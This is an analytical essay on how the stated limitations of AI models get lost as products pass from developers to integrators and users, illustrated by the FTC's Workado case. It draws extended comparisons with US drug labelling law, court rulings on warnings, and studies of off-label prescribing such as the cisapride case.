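# How stated limitations of AI models get lost as products pass to downstream deployers

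## Stated limitations and the chain from developer to user

Companies that train AI models commonly publish what the models do badly and what customers must not do with them. Other companies build products on those models and sell them to hospitals, law firms, schools and the public, and the published limits often get lost. Buyers may never hear of the limits, may ignore them, or may read advertising that promises the opposite. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades. A drug's label sets out its limits, but doctors may prescribe outside the label, and sellers have at times claimed more than the label allows.

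In 2023, two students in Norway trained several models for their bachelor's thesis to tell human writing from machine writing. They posted the models on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share models for download, under the title *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*. One of them, the "academic detector", was trained on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The students reported 98.2% accuracy for it under the heading "in-domain", which means that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Workado, an Arizona company, put this model into a product called AI Content Detector, aimed it at marketers, students and other writers, and advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

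The students had also published results for non-academic text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, reported them in its complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025). The model's best accuracy on such text was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the machine-written pieces. Workado had not altered the model or run its own tests. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, but the students had trained it only on abstracts.

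The limit was in the model's name, training data and test figures, where a reader with some knowledge of machine learning could find it, though the students never wrote "do not use this on marketing copy". It still counts as a stated limitation, meaning a published statement by the maker about where a product is unreliable, untested or not to be used. It was also published in time. The model's page, listed under the user account andreas122001 as *roberta-academic-detector* (2023), goes back at least to May 2023, and the FTC's first screenshots of the advertisements date from October. According to the FTC, Workado took its headline figure from the students' published tests.

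### Who is in the chain

The developer is the company, or here the pair of students, that trains a model and first states its limits. The integrator builds a product on someone else's model and sells it, as Workado did. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI product in its work; a university that ran essays through Workado's detector would be one. The end user is the person who reads the output, such as a lecturer looking at sentences the detector has coloured red, orange or green. The result often affects someone who never used the product, such as a student whom the lecturer then accuses of cheating. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this person the recipient.

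The term "deployer" has no settled meaning. Reed and colleagues use it for the company in the middle. Under the EU's AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system professionally. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, follows the Act and calls the company in the middle the integrator. One firm can hold several of these roles at once. Teichmann counts the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on data from one field, as a separate party.

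The developer, the integrator and the user each know different things about a model and its use. Reed and colleagues, who write as lawyers about regulated firms such as banks, say roughly that the developer knows how the model fails but not what anyone will do with it, while the user knows the task and the consequences of a mistake but may not know of failures the developer has already found. They add that the integrator, which adapts the model to the setting where harm would occur, is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the same gaps in its study of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers and integrators place ahead of a user's question. It reports that users are often unaware that these instructions shape the answers they get.

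Reed and colleagues suggest that knowledge of limitations fails to move down the chain because firms keep it to themselves, "most likely" for commercial reasons, because a firm may not realise it has created a risk, and because some risks arise only when several firms' components work together. The secrecy explanation is a guess, and it does not fit Workado, since everything the company needed was on a public web page. Secrecy may well matter more for the large commercial models.

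### Two documents and two kinds of statement

Developers state a model's limits mainly in its model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the card as a one- to two-page record that accompanies a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test results for different groups of people and different conditions, and any caveats. The idea for the out-of-scope entry came from warning labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that readers would range from software developers to the people affected by a model's decisions. That was optimistic, because the card stays with the model, and someone who buys a finished product may not learn which model it contains.

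A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may do with a model. A contract or licence makes the policy binding, but the developer cannot always enforce it. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), the developer has few ways to see what happens once a customer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, though private companies will probably comply anyway because of the legal risk.

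Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains both kinds of statement in nearby sections. Under "Known Limitations", Google DeepMind writes that the model may produce hallucinations, which are inventions presented as fact. Under "Acceptable Usage", it tells customers not to build the model into systems that, among other things, break the law or mislead people. The first is a statement about reliability, which anyone with the model can test and a regulator can check a seller's claims against. The second sets rules for use, which customers can follow or break but which aren't true or false. These rules may have nothing to do with how well the model works, so an integrator can follow all of them and still sell a product that is often wrong.

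The reverse mistake is to treat a usage rule as a technical limit. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule shifted responsibility but did not change the model. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that the tools would keep working as before and that people could still get legal or medical advice from them.

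Some statements both restrict a model's use and describe a limitation. Mitchell and colleagues give the sample entry "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes). This prohibition implies that the model does badly on short texts, and an integrator who passed on only the prohibition would leave out the reason to follow it.

### Dropped, disregarded, contradicted

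A limitation is *dropped* when it does not reach the next party. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that sends job applicants' CVs to a general-purpose model and gets back a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist does not see any warning that the model hallucinates.

Developers can make it needlessly easy for integrators to drop stated limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which covers one of Google's cheaper models, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the rules on use. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), both the limitations and the rules consist of a reference to the Gemini 3 Flash card. The acceptable-usage entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) likewise names only the previous model, 3.7 Flash, and refers readers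 to its card. These references hide nothing, but the text an integrator would need to copy is two documents away from the 3.6 Flash card.

A stated limitation is *disregarded* when someone knows about it but doesn't act on it, as when a manager knows that the AI's recommendations need checking but approves them all unread. Reed and colleagues expect this "rubber-stamping" wherever a human formally makes the final decision.

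A limitation is *contradicted* when the seller claims the opposite, as Workado did when it advertised training on blog posts. Real cases mix the three kinds. Workado also dropped a limitation when it advertised the 98.3% figure without saying that it applied to research abstracts.

These losses need different remedies, and better documents help only when a limitation is dropped. If the recruiter never sees the warning, a clearer card, a duty on the integrator to pass it on, or a line on the shortlist itself might help. Teichmann reads the AI Act as requiring something close to this, with anyone between the developer and the deployer having to pass on the limits and add any that are specific to the finished system. The manager who approves without reading already has the warning and would not read a longer one either. A change in how the work runs might help, and Reed and colleagues make the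 firm responsible for that, through staff training and its internal processes. When a limitation is contradicted, the remedy is to demand evidence. The FTC's final order bars Workado from claiming any accuracy for its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

Documents are still useful in that last situation, but only later. The FTC could show that the 98.3% claim was unfounded because the students had published their test results of 74.5% and 53.2%. If they had posted the model without those results, someone would have had to run the tests first.

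### What drug labels can and cannot teach

AI products are new, and few people have measured how often their users ignore warnings. Researchers have spent decades measuring this for prescription drugs. A drug's label is the prescribing information that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, and it legally binds mainly the manufacturer. It lists the drug's indications, which are the uses the FDA has approved. A doctor who prescribes the drug for another disease, at another dose or to another group of patients is using it off-label, and a manufacturer that markets it for such a use is engaging in off-label promotion. Much as with AI, the maker's stated limits can get lost, professionals can disregard them, and sellers can deny them. Researchers and courts have examined the results in detail.

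In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi also draws this parallel, arguing for "responsible use" labels on AI in health care, modelled on the FDA's. Ghassemi gives the example of a model that a developer has tested for turning a patient's notes into billing codes. The label could disclose a bias toward overbilling for some conditions, and would make clear that nobody should use the model to decide who gets referred to a specialist, "even though they could". This distinction is close to the one between a drug's approved and off-label uses.

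The comparison is weak in two places, the first of which is authorship. A regulator approves the drug label, whereas a developer writes its own model card, and Mitchell and colleagues let the developer define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as it likes. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations or misuse. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had such a section, and 52,983 of those contained just the site's unfilled template text. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the whole collection, described any actual risk. Most models on Hugging Face are obscure, so the figure does not describe the products people buy. Still, Hugging Face accepted the empty cards, whereas the FDA would not approve an empty drug label.

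Self-written cards also set no fixed boundary on use. Schnurr notes that a general-purpose model has not been assessed for an intended purpose, so there is no baseline for judging whether a new use departs from it. A drug use is off-label if it is not among the uses the FDA has approved, but it is hard to say what would count as off-label for a chatbot that its maker recommends for "complex knowledge workflows". Ghassemi adds that drugs are still monitored after they reach the market, with a system for reporting side effects, and that models largely are not.

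The comparison with prescribing is also weak because an integrator can change the model, while a prescriber can choose the patient and the dose but cannot change the drug. Fine-tuning is an established business. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies the base model and the computing power, and the downstream firm supplies data from its own field and sells the result. Integrators also write system prompts, connect databases from which the model draws facts, and add filters. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that these additions can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another, so tests of the bare model may not hold for the product. Their example is an invented support chatbot for employees. When someone types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds recent messages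 about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, the language model writes a crisis response, and the company files a formal report. A deployer could not have predicted this outcome from the language model's card.

A stated limitation can go out of date even when the product it describes hasn't changed. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the scoring system updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then get worse, because the new scores differ from those used to validate it. Any error rate its maker has published describes its performance with the old scores.

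An integrator can also improve on the model it uses, which makes it harder to judge for AI than for drugs whether a seller's claims contradict the developer's stated limitations. A company that says its product is more reliable than the bare model may be right. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write police reports from the cameras' audio. In Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports*, an Axon manager says the company has "access to more knobs and dials" than ordinary ChatGPT users, including a "creativity dial" that supposedly helps to keep the reports factual. According to TechSpot, a report that the tool drafted for police in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog. Neither the manager's remark nor one absurd report shows how often Draft One makes errors. Axon may have made GPT-4 more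 dependable, but someone would have to test Draft One itself on the kind of audio officers record to measure the improvement.

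## What the US drug label requires, and of whom

Before a company sells a new prescription drug in the United States, it must itself show the FDA that the drug is safe and works, and submit the proposed label with the evidence. Congress introduced these requirements in stages, which Justice Stevens traced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about an inadequate drug label. A 1906 act banned misbranded drugs, which at first meant those with false or misleading labels. From 1938, a manufacturer had to send the FDA an application, with specimens of the proposed label, before selling a new drug. The agency still had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market, and the application took effect if the agency did nothing for 60 days. In 1962, Congress shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

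Under the 1962 law, the maker must show that the drug is safe and effective under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the proposed labeling", so the FDA judges the drug when used as the draft label describes. When the agency approves the drug, it also approves the exact text of the label. A maker that later wants different wording generally has to file a supplemental application and wait for the FDA's decision.

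### What goes into the text

Federal rules fix the order of a drug label's contents. *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations, lists 17 numbered sections, preceded by a summary called the highlights. The full text begins with any boxed warning, the most prominent kind. It then covers indications, dosage, dosage forms, contraindications (situations in which nobody should use the drug), warnings and precautions, and adverse reactions. Later sections cover groups such as children and pregnant women, the clinical studies, and what doctors should tell patients. The maker may not write any of it in a promotional tone.

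The standard of evidence differs between sections of the label. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 201.57*, 2017), an indication needs "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies, and the maker may not suggest other uses elsewhere in the label. If the evidence covers only some patients, such as those with mild disease, the maker must say so. A contraindication must be based on a known hazard, and if there are no known contraindications, the maker must write "None". A warning needs much less evidence, since the maker must add one as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, even if nobody has proved that it does. The FDA can require a boxed warning for risks of death or serious injury, ordinarily based on clinical data, though serious harm to animals may be enough when there are no clinical data.

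US drug labeling rules sensibly require strong proof before a company may claim a benefit, but fairly modest evidence before it must disclose a risk. Workado did roughly the opposite when it advertised the students' best test result and left out their worst.

The FDA can also make a label cover uses that the maker never proposed. If many people believe that a drug works for some condition but the evidence suggests it doesn't, the agency may require a statement that evidence is lacking. If doctors commonly prescribe the drug for an unapproved use that carries a significant risk, the agency may require a warning about that use.

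### Whom the label binds

The main offence is misbranding. The U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, published on the government's govinfo site, defines a drug as misbranded if its label is false or misleading, or if its labelling lacks "adequate directions for use" or adequate warnings against dangerous uses and doses. The companion section, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §331*, prohibits putting a misbranded drug into interstate commerce.

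Promoting a drug for an unapproved use can misbrand it, although neither provision mentions such promotion. Krautkramer (2006), in *Neurontin and Off-Label Marketing*, explains that a maker must specify every intended use in its application to the FDA. If the approved label covers only epilepsy and the maker's staff recommend the drug for migraine, the company intends a use for which the label has no directions, and a drug without adequate directions is misbranded. The maker of Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, admitted misbranding on this ground in its 2004 guilty plea. Prosecutors can bring the charge even if the drug helps with migraine, although the constitutional protection of speech limits how far they can press it.

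A doctor who prescribes the same drug for migraine commits no offence. As Bodie (2021) explained to Congress in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, the FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while the states regulate clinicians and pharmacies. A licensed physician may therefore prescribe an approved drug off-label, unless the FDA has set conditions on its supply because of its risks. In *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, the FDA tells patients much the same, but cautions that it "has not determined that the drug is safe and effective" for such a use.

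Doctors have good reasons to prescribe off-label. Some patients have a disease with no approved drug, or have tried every approved drug without benefit. Companies often test a drug only in adults, so doctors who treat children have no label to follow. Labels also fall behind practice, because adding a new use costs the maker money and it may decide not to. Bodie cites Shea and colleagues (2018), who compared the labels of 43 cancer drugs with a reference work that Medicare, the public insurer mainly for older Americans, uses to decide what to pay for. Of the 451 uses accepted in the reference work, 56% were off-label, and Shea and colleagues rated 91% of those as well accepted. A cancer doctor who kept strictly to the labels would withhold a good deal of standard treatment.

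Bodie's worst case is a drug that becomes widely accepted for a use that proper research would have shown to be useless or dangerous. Patients then suffer the direct harm and lose time they could have spent on another treatment. This objection is hard to answer because the freedom to prescribe beyond the evidence can prevent that research from being done. Once doctors have adopted a use, the maker has less reason to pay for trials and seek approval.

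The ban on off-label promotion requires a company to prove a new use before advertising it, but it does little when a use spreads without the maker's help. Bodie describes outpatient clinics that give ketamine, an approved anaesthetic, for depression and migraine. The clinics made promotional claims about safety and effectiveness, though the FDA had reviewed no clinical data that could support them. They were in the position of a deployer, claiming more for the product than was on its label.

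### The doctor as learned intermediary

Drug makers write prescribing information for doctors. Under injury law, a manufacturer normally has to warn the person who uses its product, but for prescription drugs and many medical devices it has to warn only the doctor, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024). The doctor then has to tell the patient whatever matters for the decision. If the doctor doesn't, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not against the maker. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine. *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, reports support for the doctrine in every state.

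Courts give two main reasons. First, the doctor can understand technical warnings and knows the patient's history, so can judge which risks matter in a particular case. Second, a manufacturer could send patients only a general list, and several courts have feared that a long list of remote side effects would frighten people away from treatment they need. Reed Smith adds that FDA restrictions would prevent manufacturers from telling patients anything about off-label uses. This is slightly overstated, since the FDA can require a warning about a common off-label use, but for most such uses the doctor is probably the only one in a position to advise.

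Some courts make exceptions to the doctrine where the doctor's role is small. Arnold & Porter's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2014), also from a law firm, traces the doctrine to a 1966 federal appeals decision and describes two exceptions. Some courts have required manufacturers to warn recipients directly in mass vaccination programmes, where the usual relationship between doctor and patient may not exist. A few courts have required the same for contraceptives, reasoning that healthy people largely choose these products for themselves. Direct advertising to consumers is a possible third exception, but *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007), an Indiana Law Review article, found only one case that had adopted it, *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories*.

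Everywhere else the doctrine assumes that the doctor reads the warning, understands it, weighs it for the patient and passes on what matters. The *Himes* case tested the assumption that the doctor reads it. Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroshock therapy for severe depression and alleged that they left her with permanent brain damage and memory loss. She sued Somatics, which made the device, for failing to warn her doctor of those risks. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The California Supreme Court ruled that she could still win by showing that he would have told her of the stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused treatment, even against his advice.

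Somatics's lawyer also argued that the doctor had never read any of the material the company sent him. The court left open whether that would break the link between the missing warning and the injury. If it does, a manufacturer can defend a poor warning by arguing that the doctor would not have read a good one. Reed Smith quotes a federal appeals court that in 1987 refused to abandon the doctrine merely because doctors were allegedly not doing their part. On that view, the responsibility belongs to doctors alone.

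### Keeping the label current

Many drug hazards are discovered only after the drug is on sale, and *Wyeth v. Levine* settled who has to act on them. In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, directly into a vein, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm. Wyeth had warned on the label that injection into an artery could cause gangrene and amputation, but had not specifically warned about the risk of IV push. Giving the drug through a drip would have removed nearly all of that risk, because a drip starts with saline, which does not flow properly unless the needle is in the vein.

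There was also evidence that the assistant had disregarded the label by giving more than the labelled dose and continuing to inject after Levine complained of pain. The jury still found Wyeth liable, rejecting its argument that the assistant's conduct relieved it of responsibility. The jury set total damages at $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for Levine's earlier settlement with the clinic.

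Wyeth argued on appeal that it could not have obeyed both the Vermont jury and the FDA, which had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. A regulation on "changes being effected" lets a maker add or strengthen a warning as soon as it files the change, without waiting for approval. The FDA can reject the new wording later, and a maker has a defence if there is clear evidence that the agency would have done so, but Wyeth had no such evidence. The majority called it a central premise of drug regulation that "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times".

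The history of the Phenergan label supports the majority. Wyeth learned of the first amputation in 1967, and Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 before hers. Wyeth applied to revise the label in 1981, and the FDA took 17 years to approve the change. In 1987 the agency suggested new wording on injection into arteries. Wyeth submitted a version the next year, but in 1996 the agency told it to keep the old text. The trial judge found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between IV push and a drip. The FDA had some 11,000 drugs to monitor with limited resources, and manufacturers knew more about their own products. Justice Breyer voted with the majority but warned that lawsuits can interfere with the cautions the FDA wants on a label, and noted the argument that they raise drug prices beyond what some patients can pay.

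Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided the other way for generic drugs in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Doctors had prescribed Reglan, a brand of the digestive drug metoclopramide, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, and their pharmacists had supplied generic versions. Both women took the drug for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Since 1985 the package insert had carried a statement that treatment beyond 12 weeks "has not been evaluated and cannot be recommended", so their doctors had prescribed far past a stated limitation. The women argued that the label understated the danger. In studies, up to 29% of patients who took the drug for several years developed the disorder, but the FDA did not order a boxed warning until 2009.

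A 1984 law lets a generic maker skip the clinical trials if it shows that its drug is equivalent to an approved one, but it must use the same label. The FDA read this as a continuing duty, so a generic maker could not strengthen a warning by itself or write to doctors with a substantially new one. It could only ask the FDA to take the matter up with the brand's maker. Five justices concluded that the generic companies could not have obeyed state law without breaking federal law, so the women's suits failed. Justice Thomas acknowledged that this result "makes little sense" from the women's point of view, because they could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

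Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that generics made up 75% of prescriptions dispensed in 2009, and that for between a third and a half of generic drugs nobody still sold the brand. In those cases, it is hard to see who would have both the power to change the label promptly and a reason to fear a lawsuit. The majority replied that new information about old drugs is rare and that Congress or the FDA could change the rules. The court widened the gap in *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), which Justia summarises. A patient had taken the generic painkiller sulindac, whose label did not specifically mention toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction. The patient had won more than $21 million by arguing that the drug's design was defective, but lost it because that claim also depended on whether the warnings were adequate.

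### What a model card lacks

US law does not require a regulator to approve model cards. Approval would give users and courts an agreed text to start from, but the Phenergan label shows that it would not ensure the text was adequate. The company and the regulator corresponded about that label for 17 years without properly considering the injection method that led to Levine losing her arm.

Developers also choose which sections a model card has. A drug maker that leaves out a section must say so in a note at the end of the table of contents, and one that knows of no contraindications must write "None". A doctor can therefore tell whether a drug has no known contraindications or the section was left out. Someone who finds no limitations section in a model card can't tell whether the developer knew of none or just didn't write the section. Integrators also have no general duty under US federal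 law to pass the card on, while a generic drug maker must reproduce the brand's warnings. A similar rule for AI would stop integrators from dropping limitations, but *Mensing* is a reason to let them add their own warnings.

No federal law for model cards corresponds to the ban on misbranded drugs. The FTC could act against Workado because of what the company told its customers, but a drug maker breaks the law by shipping a drug without adequate warnings, whatever its advertisements say. The drug statute also covers medical devices, so it applies to an AI product that legally counts as a device, but normally not to a general-purpose chatbot.

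There may also be no licensed professional between the developer and the user. An integrator sits between them, but it needs no licence, does not know the individual user and earns money from the sale. Users who are doctors or lawyers are licensed professionals, but they are trained in medicine or law, not in how language models fail. A member of the public using a chatbot is closer to someone at a mass vaccination clinic, where nobody weighs the risks for each person. Some courts have required vaccine makers to warn recipients directly in that setting.

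## Cisapride and the evidence on off-label prescribing

Courts that apply the learned intermediary doctrine assume that doctors read a drug's warnings and act on them. In the late 1990s, researchers had an unusually good chance to test this assumption with cisapride, a heartburn drug that Janssen sold in the United States as Propulsid. Cisapride could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, mostly in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs, and Janssen had written to doctors to identify those illnesses and drugs.

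### A heartburn drug with a growing list of warnings

The FDA approved cisapride in 1993. The drug speeds the movement of food through the gut, but it can also lengthen the QT interval, the part of a heartbeat in which the main chambers contract and then recover. If the interval becomes too long, the heart can slip into torsades de pointes, a fast, unstable rhythm that may be fatal. The liver breaks down cisapride with an enzyme called CYP3A4, which several common antibiotics and antifungals block. A patient who takes one of them with cisapride can end up with far more cisapride in the blood than the doctor intended.

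US doctors received a letter about some of these combinations in October 1995. A second letter, Janssen's *Important Safety and Efficacy Information* (1998), went out on 26 June 1998 with an expanded boxed warning. Janssen named nine drugs that nobody should take with cisapride, along with several groups of drugs that themselves lengthen the QT interval. It also said that patients with kidney failure, heart failure, low potassium and some other conditions should not take cisapride. Janssen wrote three times in the letter that its lists of drugs "are not comprehensive". It asked doctors to reserve cisapride for adults with night-time heartburn that simpler remedies had not relieved.

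By then the FDA (1998) had received 38 reports of deaths in the United States, though it could not directly link them to the drug. Janssen also described deaths among infants and children, for whom nobody had established that cisapride was safe or effective. Giving it to children was off-label use, but giving it to patients with heart failure was more serious because the label advised against it.

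### What changed after the 1998 letter

Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, measured the effect of the new label and letter. They used records from two managed care organisations (health insurers that also organise care) and one state's Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes). They counted, for the year before the change and the year after it, the cisapride users who had an illness or another prescription that ruled the drug out. The records covered 24,840 cisapride users in the first year and 22,459 in the second, with some patients in both.

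In the first year, 26% of cisapride users at one insurer, 30% at the other and 60% in Medicaid should not have been taking the drug. In the second year, the shares were 24%, 28% and 58%. Smalley and colleagues found only minor reductions among new users too, so doctors' reluctance to take existing patients off the drug probably doesn't fully explain the small declines.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the letter. The first-year figures also include patients whose illness Janssen had not yet listed, so they do not measure how often doctors prescribed against the label in force at the time. The second-year prescribing is harder to excuse. A year after the warning, 24% of users at one site and at least 25% at every other site were still taking the drug against the label.

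The 1998 letter looks more effective in claims data from a large New England insurer. After June 1998, the share of cisapride prescriptions that patients collected on the same day as a prohibited drug fell by 66%, though the 1995 letter had had no visible effect. The 1998 letter also went to more people and came with press coverage and a direct approach to the organisations that supply pharmacies with drug information, so its wording may explain little of the drop.

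Both results can be true, because Smalley and colleagues counted illnesses as well as drugs. A pharmacist's computer can detect two drugs that interact badly, but it usually has no record that the customer has heart failure. If most of the patients at risk had a listed illness, pharmacists could have stopped many of the bad combinations without changing the total much.

Pharmacists had more chance to intervene in the Netherlands, where every pharmacy had software that checked each new prescription for drug interactions. In *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands*, De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues (2002) followed 30,051 cisapride users through pharmacy records. Janssen funded the study with an unrestricted grant. The Dutch label had carried warnings about three antifungals since May 1995, and a letter to doctors followed that October. Three more drugs went onto the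 list in August 1996, including the antibiotic clarithromycin, which tripled the concentration of cisapride in healthy volunteers.

De Bruin and colleagues compared how often patients took a listed drug alongside cisapride with how often this would happen by chance, given how many people took each drug. The two rates were about equal in 1995 and 1996, but by 1998 the actual rate was 55% of the chance rate. The overlap still rose from 40 days per 10,000 days on cisapride in 1994 to 63 in 1998. Doctors had begun to prescribe clarithromycin widely against *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, and cisapride was also used by people with stomach complaints.

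These figures may overstate the danger, because De Bruin and colleagues assumed that patients took everything they collected, and some may have stopped cisapride when they started the antibiotic. Overlap with the antifungal ketoconazole fell to 18% of the chance level by 1998, while overlap with fluconazole, another antifungal, was 59% above it. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that doctors may have switched patients to fluconazole after the earlier warnings about similar drugs, though they could not test this. If so, the first warning moved some patients from one dangerous combination to another.

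### The end of general sales

In January 2000, the FDA (2000) announced another label change, advising doctors to record a patient's heart rhythm and order blood tests before prescribing cisapride. It had analysed 270 reports of harm, 70 of them deaths, and found that about 85% involved patients with a known risk factor. Two months later, the FDA (2000) announced that Janssen would end general prescription access in the United States. By the end of 1999, the agency had received 341 reports, 80 of them deaths. It cancelled a public meeting planned for April on how to reduce the harm. Doctors could still obtain cisapride for severely ill patients under a research protocol, for which Janssen (2000) required an ethics board's approval and the patient's signed consent.

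Death reports of this kind are a weak measure of how dangerous a drug is, because doctors submit them voluntarily and publicity probably encourages more of them. Wysowski, Corken and colleagues (2001), in *Postmarketing reports of QT prolongation and ventricular arrhythmia in association with cisapride*, found better evidence in the details of the reports. In some patients, the rhythm disturbance went away when they stopped the drug and returned when they took it again, and some had no other identified risk. The researchers concluded that cisapride could cause the disturbance, and the FDA judged that this risk outweighed the benefit of relieving heartburn.

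If about 85% of the reported cases involved known risks, following the label exactly would have prevented most of the harm but probably not all of it. Janssen and the FDA revised the label several times, then ended general sales when the revisions did not reduce the risk enough.

### How common off-label prescribing is

Cisapride was an extreme case, because doctors prescribed it to patients despite warnings on the label against giving it to them. More often, the label doesn't mention the off-label use. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used national data from 2001 to match 160 common drugs with the diagnoses doctors prescribed them for. They estimated that 21% of use, or about 150 million prescriptions and other mentions, was for a diagnosis the FDA had not approved. Of that use, 73% had little or no scientific support, with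 a margin of error from 61% to 84%. About 15% of all use of these drugs was therefore both off-label and poorly supported.

The off-label share of prescriptions varied widely between drugs. According to a summary by AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, cardiac drugs and epilepsy drugs had the highest shares, at 46% each. Psychiatric drugs had the weakest evidence, with strong support for only 4% of their off-label use. Radley and colleagues looked only at diagnoses, so their figures leave out unapproved doses and patient ages.

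Poor evidence does not prove that patients came to harm. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, looked for harm directly in electronic records from primary care clinics in Quebec. They followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 11.8% were off-label, and 81% of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence. Off-label prescriptions led to 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of use, against 12.5 for prescriptions within the label. After adjustment for differences between patients, the off-label rate was 44% higher.

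The excess adverse events came from off-label uses that lacked strong evidence. Patients who took a drug for an off-label use with strong evidence had adverse events at about the same rate as patients who took it as labelled. The evidence for a use therefore seems to have mattered more than the FDA's approval, as one would hope if approval is mainly a way of checking evidence.

Eguale and colleagues could not assign patients to drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Dreischulte, an outside commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, thought that off-label patients were probably more vulnerable from the start, and that this may be one reason makers had left such patients out of trials. If so, some of the 44% difference reflects the patients' frailty, and the lack of information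 from the maker about a group of patients would be a hint that they are harder to treat safely.

In some fields, doctors could not do their work if they prescribed only within the label. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (Chansky, Price and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer treatment is off-label, and a large study in which 62% of children's outpatient visits ended with an off-label prescription. The study of 43 cancer drugs that Bodie described to Congress rated 91% of their off-label uses as well accepted, whereas Radley and colleagues found that 73% of off-label uses were poorly supported. But the cancer study started from a reference work that listed accepted uses, so it did not count uses that doctors had simply tried.

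### What doctors know about the label

Doctors can weigh a label sensibly only if they know roughly what it covers. Chen, Wynia and colleagues (2009), in *U.S. physician knowledge of the FDA-approved indications and evidence base*, mailed a survey to 599 primary care doctors and 600 psychiatrists. For 14 pairs of a drug and a condition, they asked whether the FDA had approved that use. About 47% replied, and they resembled those who did not. The average respondent got 55% of the pairs right, when random guessing would get about half. For drugs the doctor had prescribed in the past year, the average was 60%.

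Doctors were more likely to believe that the FDA had approved a use when the evidence for it was good (the correlation was 0.74). They seem to have inferred approval from what they knew of the research. A doctor who wrongly believes that an established off-label treatment is approved is still giving good care. The mistake is dangerous when the evidence is poor, and 41% of the doctors believed that the FDA had approved at least one use with poor evidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of quetiapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in people with dementia.

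More recent findings are not much better. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 509 internists, cardiologists and cancer doctors for *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices*. Of these, 41% reported at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs, and 17% reported the same for medical devices, a category that includes some AI products. The doctors rated themselves, so their real knowledge could be better or worse.

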